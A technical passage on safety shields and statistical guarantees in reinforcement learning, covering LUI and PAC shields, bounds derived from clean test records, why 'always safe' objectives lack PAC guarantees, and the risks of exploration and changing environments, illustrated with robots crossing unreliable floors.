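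The next table gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes for the final policies under the two pessimistic shields.

| Environment | LUI | PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.89, 8.3% | 15.54, 8.2% |
| Antlion | 5.27, 4.4% | 6.33, 2.8% |
| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity | 8.27, 4.0% | −2.56, 0.0% |

In the "gravity" environment, the PAC intervals remained so wide that the agent was perfectly safe but lost points on average. With LUI, it earned a reward and stayed below the 5% threshold. In the fifth environment, "sinkholes", 3.7% of episodes were unsafe with LUI. The goals there are far apart, so the result depended strongly on which one the agent happened to find.

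More frequent updates did not always help. With updates to the LUI shield every 250 episodes, 12.9% of aircraft episodes and 9.7% of antlion episodes were unsafe. With updates every 2,000 episodes, the shares fell to 7.0% and 4.0%. In gravity, the unsafe share rose from 0% to 8.2%, while the reward rose from −2.32 to 12.92. Each update changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt its policy again. A longer interval also gives it more time to explore before the first update.

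### When pessimism keeps an agent on a dangerous route

In the aircraft environment, both pessimistic shields exceeded the 5% threshold, while one of the less pessimistic estimates led to a policy that was unsafe in only 5.2% of episodes. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early on and uses it often. The intervals along this route narrow, so it looks safer than routes the agent has hardly tried. The shield then keeps the agent on the familiar route, even if a safer one exists.

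The action with the lowest upper bound on risk is not always the action with the lowest risk, as the old and new passages from the previous section show. The old passage has a worst-case risk of 0.11 and the new one 0.14. With p = 0.05, neither is acceptable, and a fallback rule with a margin of 0.01 allows only the old one. If the true risks equal the point estimates, 0.10 for the old passage and 0.095 for the new one, the robot keeps using the more dangerous passage, and the shield keeps it from collecting the data that would reveal the mistake. The worst-case bound of 0.11 is still correct in this case.

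An optimistic shield avoids this trap because it allows an action until the data show that the action is too dangerous. But the agent may have to commit many violations before they do. On the robot's short route, where the floor gives way with probability 0.2, the lower end of a Hoeffding interval with α = 0.00001 typically passes 0.05 only after about 270 crossings and 54 falls. LUI reacts much faster, needing only a single fall within the first nine crossings, but a few unlucky falls can just as easily make it block a safe route. In antlion, the pessimistic shields were also the safer ones. An optimistic shield earned a reward of 6.66, but 6.0% of its episodes were unsafe.

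### The missing guarantee

All of these estimates approach the true probabilities if the agent keeps making every transition, but only PAC intervals provide a guarantee after a finite number of observations. Even this guarantee weakens when the model is updated repeatedly. Brorholt and colleagues divided a permitted error of 10% among the transitions but not among the updates, so the confidence that every successive model is correct can be lower than 90%. Models learned with IOALERGIA also have no finite-data guarantee. Shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built from point estimates often missed their safety threshold when samples were small.

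Supporters can reply that a model need not be accurate everywhere. In the adaptive experiments, the average error over all transitions fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards, because the agent kept to a few routes and mainly improved the estimates along them. The shield then usually found actions that met the threshold, except in the aircraft environment and sometimes with PAC intervals. A designer can measure the final policy's risk in a simulator, as the researchers did with the true model. But when a robot learns in a real building, this test comes too late to prevent falls during training.

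The argument that worst-case methods prevent exploration is also weaker for budget shields. If the long route is free of risk, a robust budget shield with p = 0.05 lets the robot try the never-crossed passage in 5% of runs, even though the upper bound on a fall there is 1. As crossings without a fall bring the bound down, the shield allows the passage more often. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, the bound reaches 0.05 after only 238 such crossings, not many more than the 190 required with LUI, which gives no guarantee. Much of the delay with PAC intervals therefore comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and a better interval would remove that part.

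The risk budget leaves no room for exploration if the safest known route already uses all of it. With a budget of 0.05, this happens when that route's worst-case risk is 0.05, and if its worst-case risk is higher, no robust shield exists. The designers can then let the agent act on an estimate, which is easiest to defend where violations during training do little harm, as in a game or a simulator. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making the safety threshold stricter. Tappler and colleagues make a similar change in one step at the end of training, when their shield switches from treating untried actions as harmless to blocking them.

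## What finite data can establish about unobserved dangers

If an action has never gone wrong, it may be safe, or nobody may have tried it often enough to reveal the danger. Suppose ten test robots take the short route, where the floor gives way with probability 0.2. Each robot gets across with probability 0.8, so all ten do with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. About one design team in nine running this test would therefore see no falls, even though the route's risk is four times a limit of p = 0.05.

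### What a clean record proves

Let r be the unknown probability of a fall. If the crossings are independent, n of them all succeed with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this probability equals 0.05, because any larger r would make a clean record less likely than that. For ten crossings,

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

Ten clean crossings therefore support a bound no lower than 25.9%. To lower the bound to 5%, the designers need 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 clean crossings. For small bounds, the number required is close to 3 divided by the bound, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. A bound of 1% requires 299 clean crossings, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995.

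Such a test also rejects many good routes. A route with a true risk of 1%, well within the 5% limit, still has a 45% chance of at least one fall in 59 crossings. Designers who decide in advance to tolerate one fall need 93 crossings.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If 1,000 candidate routes all had a risk of just over 5%, nearly 50 would pass the test, and every route that passed would be too dangerous. How much the designers should trust a pass therefore depends on what kinds of routes they test.

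### Transitions that nobody has seen

More clean crossings lower the bound but never bring it to zero. If the fall probability were 0.01/n, all n crossings would still be clean about 99% of the time. So no sample can prove that a transition is absent from the true MDP. Designers who need to rule one out need knowledge from outside the data.

The designers may know the transition graph, for instance from the building's plans. If the graph contains no transition from a cell to a fall, they know without testing that the risk there is zero. But they can't work out from the graph alone how much data they need. In the slippery hall, the robot falls with probability 0.0005 per step and gets out with the same probability. There is a 37% chance that neither happens in 1,000 steps. The designers would then know from the graph that the robot will eventually fall or get out, but they would have almost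 no idea which is more likely.

Alternatively, they may know a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Ashok and colleagues use such a bound to estimate the probability of ever reaching a target, which here would be an unsafe state. Every simulation is finite, so their algorithm has to judge when a run that circles among safe states will do so forever. If some action could lead out of the circle, it would do so with probability at least r, where r is now the known lower bound. Trying that action n times would miss the exit with probability at most (1 − r)ⁿ. To keep this below a permitted error α, the algorithm needs

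n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − r)

tries of every action that seems to stay inside. With r = 0.05 and α = 0.05, n is again 59. Without the assumption, 59 clean crossings show that the risk is at most 5%. With it, they show that the robot cannot fall at all.

A larger model needs a smaller α for each transition. The algorithm divides the total error by the number of state-action pairs and by 1/r, the largest possible number of outcomes of one action. For 1,000 pairs, r = 0.01 and a total error of 0.05, each pair needs 1,444 tries.

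Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems, including 5 two-player games. In the grey-box version, the algorithm was also given the number of possible outcomes of each action. The table gives the width of the resulting interval for the target probability in five cases. A width of 1 means the run provided no information about that probability.

| Model | States | Width, grey box | Width, black box |
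|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 0 | 1 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| FireWire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

With the extra knowledge, the interval was narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16 problems. Without it, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on only 6 problems and had a width of 1 on 5 others. Even the results without it were a large advance over an algorithm that Brázdil and colleagues published in 2014, which would need about 10³³⁸ simulation steps before its first update on the consensus protocol.

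Ashok and colleagues consider the lower bound a light assumption in many settings. For example, chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and a program can read the smallest probability off a model written for PRISM. But someone has to guess the bound for a floor in a real building. Suppose the designers assume r = 0.01 and the floor actually gives way once in 1,000 crossings. They need 299 crossings without a fall to rule one out, and they have a 74% chance of getting them. A robot that then crosses 1,000 times has a 63% chance of falling.

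### How a tiny leak changes the answer

An overlooked transition undermines a claim about an endless run much more than a claim about the next k steps. Consider a system with two states, safe and unsafe, that at each step moves from safe to unsafe with a small probability r, the leak, and otherwise stays where it is. The risk of reaching the unsafe state within k steps is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, which is at most kr.

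| Leak per step | Risk in 100 steps | Risk in 1 million steps | Risk with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.632 | 1 |

Suppose the designers watch 100,000 steps and see no violation. This happens about 90% of the time with a leak of 10⁻⁶ and almost always with a leak of 10⁻⁹, so the record barely helps to distinguish the three rows. The difference between them hardly matters over the next 100 steps, but over an unlimited run the risk is either 0 or 1, depending on the row.

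Therefore, no test can reliably certify the leak-free system for an unlimited run while rarely certifying a leaking one. Suppose a test certifies the leak-free system with probability c after a fixed number of samples. If a leak is small enough, samples from the leaking system will almost certainly look the same as samples from the leak-free one, so the test certifies the leaking system with a probability as close to c as we like. A test that certifies any leaking system with probability at most 5% can thus certify the leak-free system with probability at most 5%.

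The same sensitivity can make an agent choose badly. Suppose a robot can wait in a hall, which is safe, or jump down a shaft, which is certain to destroy it. Each probability in the learned model is off by one in a million, so the model gives waiting a one-in-a-million chance of a fall at each step and gives a jump a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the robot maximizes its chance of staying safe forever under this model, it jumps, because its chance is zero if it keeps waiting. With a horizon of 100 steps, it would wait. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar example to prove that "always safe" is not robust. However small the model's error, the best policy for the model can have no chance of staying safe in the true MDP, even though another policy is certain to stay safe.

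### Which formulas an agent can learn

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determined which LTL formulas have PAC guarantees. They consider algorithms that know the states, actions and labels of a finite MDP but nothing about its transition probabilities, and that can sample any action in any state. For every accuracy ε and error probability α, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − α, find a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/α and the numbers of states and actions, and must not depend on the transition probabilities.

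They proved that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any path determine whether the path satisfies the formula. "Safe for k steps" is finitary for every fixed k, and so is "the drone arrives within 30 minutes". "Always safe", "eventually reaches the goal" and the hospital robot's rule about disinfection are not finitary.

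The proof centers on a pair of MDPs that look alike until something rare happens. For example, a robot might be in a hall with a red door and a blue door. At each step, it tries one door, which opens with probability r; otherwise, the robot stays in the hall. In one building, the red door leads to the goal and the blue door leads to a shaft, which the robot must never enter. In the other building, the destinations are swapped.

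1. In each building, the best policy always tries the correct door and has no risk. Under any policy, some door eventually opens. Since the doors are swapped, a policy with risk x in one building has risk 1 − x in the other. No policy can therefore be within ε of the best in both buildings if ε is below 1/2.
2. Until a door opens, the data are the same in both buildings. If no door opens during the N samples, the algorithm fails with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the buildings.
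3. The probability that no door opens is at least (1 − r)ᴺ. To keep the failure probability within α in both buildings, the algorithm needs ½(1 − r)ᴺ ≤ α, which gives N ≥ ln(2α) / ln(1 − r).

For α = 0.05, this is 230 samples if r is 0.01 and about 2.3 million if r is one in a million. Since the algorithm is not given r, which can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough.

To extend the proof to every non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues show that each has an infinite path on which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula holds. For "always safe", this is a path that stays safe forever but could turn unsafe after any number of steps. They then label the states of the two MDPs so that the formula's truth depends only on which door opens. For the converse, they turn a finitary formula into a reward over a fixed number of steps, and PAC algorithms for maximizing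 such rewards already exist.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for specifications of the form "always safe". They count how many poor policies an algorithm produces over an unlimited run, rather than how many samples it needs to produce a good one. Their theorem covers fewer formulas, but either result rules out a general guarantee for ℙ≤p [F unsafe] from data alone.

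### Ways around the theorem

The theorem applies to algorithms that must work in every MDP. If the smallest transition probability is known, the formula gives a finite N, and the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues comes with a guarantee. Their algorithm can also stop at any time and report its current interval. Yang and colleagues call this a best-effort guarantee, because the interval may run from 0 to 1.

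*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes that the designers know how soon a run shows its long-term behaviour. Every run in a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and keeps revisiting every state in it. The recurrence time T is the number of steps within which a run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, visited every state of such a set twice. Given T, the algorithm finds a policy within 6ε of the best for any LTL formula, without needing the transition graph. The number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities. In the hall with two doors, T grows as r shrinks.

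Designers who do not know T can calculate an upper limit on it from the smallest transition probability, but that limit may be enormous. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, Perez and colleagues' formula gives about 600 billion steps.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses a decreasing guess for the smallest probability. In stage j, the algorithm assumes this probability is at least 1/2ʲ and sets both the accuracy and the permitted probability of failure to 1/2ʲ. If the true value is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards. The permitted failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm produces is therefore exactly optimal. On standard benchmarks, optimal policies appeared quickly. But that stage depends on the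 unknown probabilities and on the gap between the best and second-best policies, so an observer can't tell whether the algorithm has reached it. The result therefore gives a designer no bound to use when deciding whether to switch the robot on.

Another response is to change the objective. Perez and colleagues explain that discounted rewards and rewards over a fixed number of steps are both learnable because small errors in the probabilities change them only slightly. But a discounted version of "always safe" gives later violations less weight. With a discount of 1% per step, a violation 1,000 steps ahead counts 0.004% as much as an immediate one, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it.

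Data can therefore support a claim that leaves out later risk, but a claim that includes later risk needs an assumption that the data cannot confirm. A long finite horizon is a compromise, but it requires much more testing than the mission's length. In the two-state system, limiting the risk over N steps to 5% requires a leak r that satisfies (1 − r)ᴺ ≥ 0.95. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes N · ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 clean steps, or about 58 steps of testing for every step of the mission. A ten-year patrol would need 584 years of clean operation, which a fleet of 584 robots could supply in one year.

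Designers can reduce this burden if the agent ends up somewhere permanently safe. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* studies when this is possible.

This 2026 paper studies systems subject to random disturbances whose distribution is unknown. Under its assumptions, such a system can have a positive chance of staying safe forever only if it has a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can make it leave. Designers can then use data for the finite period before the system enters that set, and their knowledge of which disturbances are possible for the time after. The robot's goal is such a set if nothing can move the robot out of it, but this is again a claim that certain transitions don't exist.

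### Collecting the data safely

Estimating how often the floor gives way means letting robots fall, which the discussion so far has ignored. About 200 of the 1,000 test crossings that give a robust budget shield most of its possible freedom end in a fall. A test that stops at the first fall causes only one, and on this route it ends after five crossings on average. The designers then know that the route failed the test, but they have only a rough idea of its risk.

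Algorithms with PAC guarantees often make the agent try unfamiliar actions. The algorithm by Perez and colleagues treats every action it has tried too few times as certain to succeed, so that the agent will try it. This is efficient in a simulator but dangerous in a building with weak floors.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start from existing data, either from earlier runs or from a simulator, so their guarantee during training does not cover the collection of those data. Earlier runs have already exposed someone to the risk, and a simulator may not match the real environment. A million clean crossings in simulation show that the simulated floor gives way at most about three times in a million. But if the programmers did not know about the weak floor, the simulated one never gives way. To check the simulator against the building, the designers need real crossings, and 59 clean ones again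 show only that the floor gives way at most 5% of the time.

Forbidding unfamiliar actions avoids these accidents but does not reduce the uncertainty about those actions. Brorholt and colleagues describe a direct conflict between limiting violations during training and learning a safe, rewarding policy. Restricting the agent's random choices to actions the shield allowed kept it from finding better routes in the antlion and gravity environments. It did not significantly affect the reward in some other environments, where the first acceptable route was good enough. In most environments, agents that explored outside the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

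The risk of exploring outside the shield depends on the environment. Suppose a robot passes a junction once per episode, and one of the four actions there is fatal. If it chooses at random 5% of the time, it takes the fatal action through exploration in 1.25% of episodes. Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing the random choices towards states and actions with little data, which would avoid repeating tests with clear outcomes.

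A more cautious approach starts from a policy that is already safe. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) requires each new policy to keep the violation probability within the limit from every state where the previous policy did, so the set of states with acceptable risk can grow but not shrink. The agent collects its data under these policies. The method assumes that every run ends within a finite time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the guarantees of such methods, which rely on Lyapunov functions, depend on accurate learned estimates of future violations. These estimates can be wrong about dangers the agent has not yet encountered.

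Sometimes an agent can learn about a danger without touching it. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that explores unknown territory and can see obstacles only when it gets close. Their shield treats everything out of sight as unsafe. As the robot moves, its sensors show that some of this territory is free, and the shield then lets the robot enter it. In their experiments, no robot collided with anything, and each update of the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. The method needs a model of how the robot moves and a list, made in advance, of all the obstacles that might appear. The dangers must also be visible from a distance, so the method would not help with a weak floor that looks sound.

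### Changing environments and missing variables

All the bounds in this section assume that the probabilities stay the same. Suppose 1,000 robots cross a sound floor without falling, and then a leaking pipe raises the risk of a fall to 20%. Two of the next ten robots fall. If the designers pool all 1,010 crossings, they get an observed frequency of 0.2% and a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%, although the true risk is now 20%. Brorholt and colleagues state that they assume an unchanging environment.

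Designers can discard old data, but this limits how strict a bound they can reach. If they keep only the last 59 crossings, even a clean record supports no bound below 5%. Suppose instead that the risk rises by at most 0.01 percentage points per crossing. After n clean crossings, the current risk is then at most the usual bound, about 3/n, plus 0.0001 · n for the possible rise. This sum is smallest at around 173 crossings, where it is about 3.4%, so no clean record, however long, gives a tighter bound by this method. The limit on how fast the risk can rise is also another assumption from outside the data.

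A missing variable can cause the same kind of error in an environment that never changes. Suppose the floor is sound when dry and gives way with probability 0.4 when wet, and the designers test it equally often in both conditions without recording the weather. They find a risk of 0.2. More tests narrow the interval around 0.2, but the true risk on a wet day is far outside that interval. A robust shield does not help, because its intervals cover only the error in estimating the average. If the agent works mostly on wet days because it earns more then, its risk will be close to twice the estimate.

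Wear is harder to detect because each test affects the result of the next. A floor that holds for exactly 100 crossings will pass the 59-crossing test, then collapse under the 101st robot. Similarly, a year of clean operation by the fleet of 584 robots can't reveal a part that fails in its third year, because no robot in the test was that old.

The designers can fix this by adding the missing variable to the state, but each added variable divides the data among more states. With two kinds of weather, two loads and ten levels of wear, one cell becomes 40 states. To bound the risk at 5% in all of them, with 95% confidence overall, the designers need 131 clean crossings in each state, or 5,240 in total. They also have to think of the variable first, because they can learn from past crossings that falls are more common in the rain only if somebody recorded the weather.
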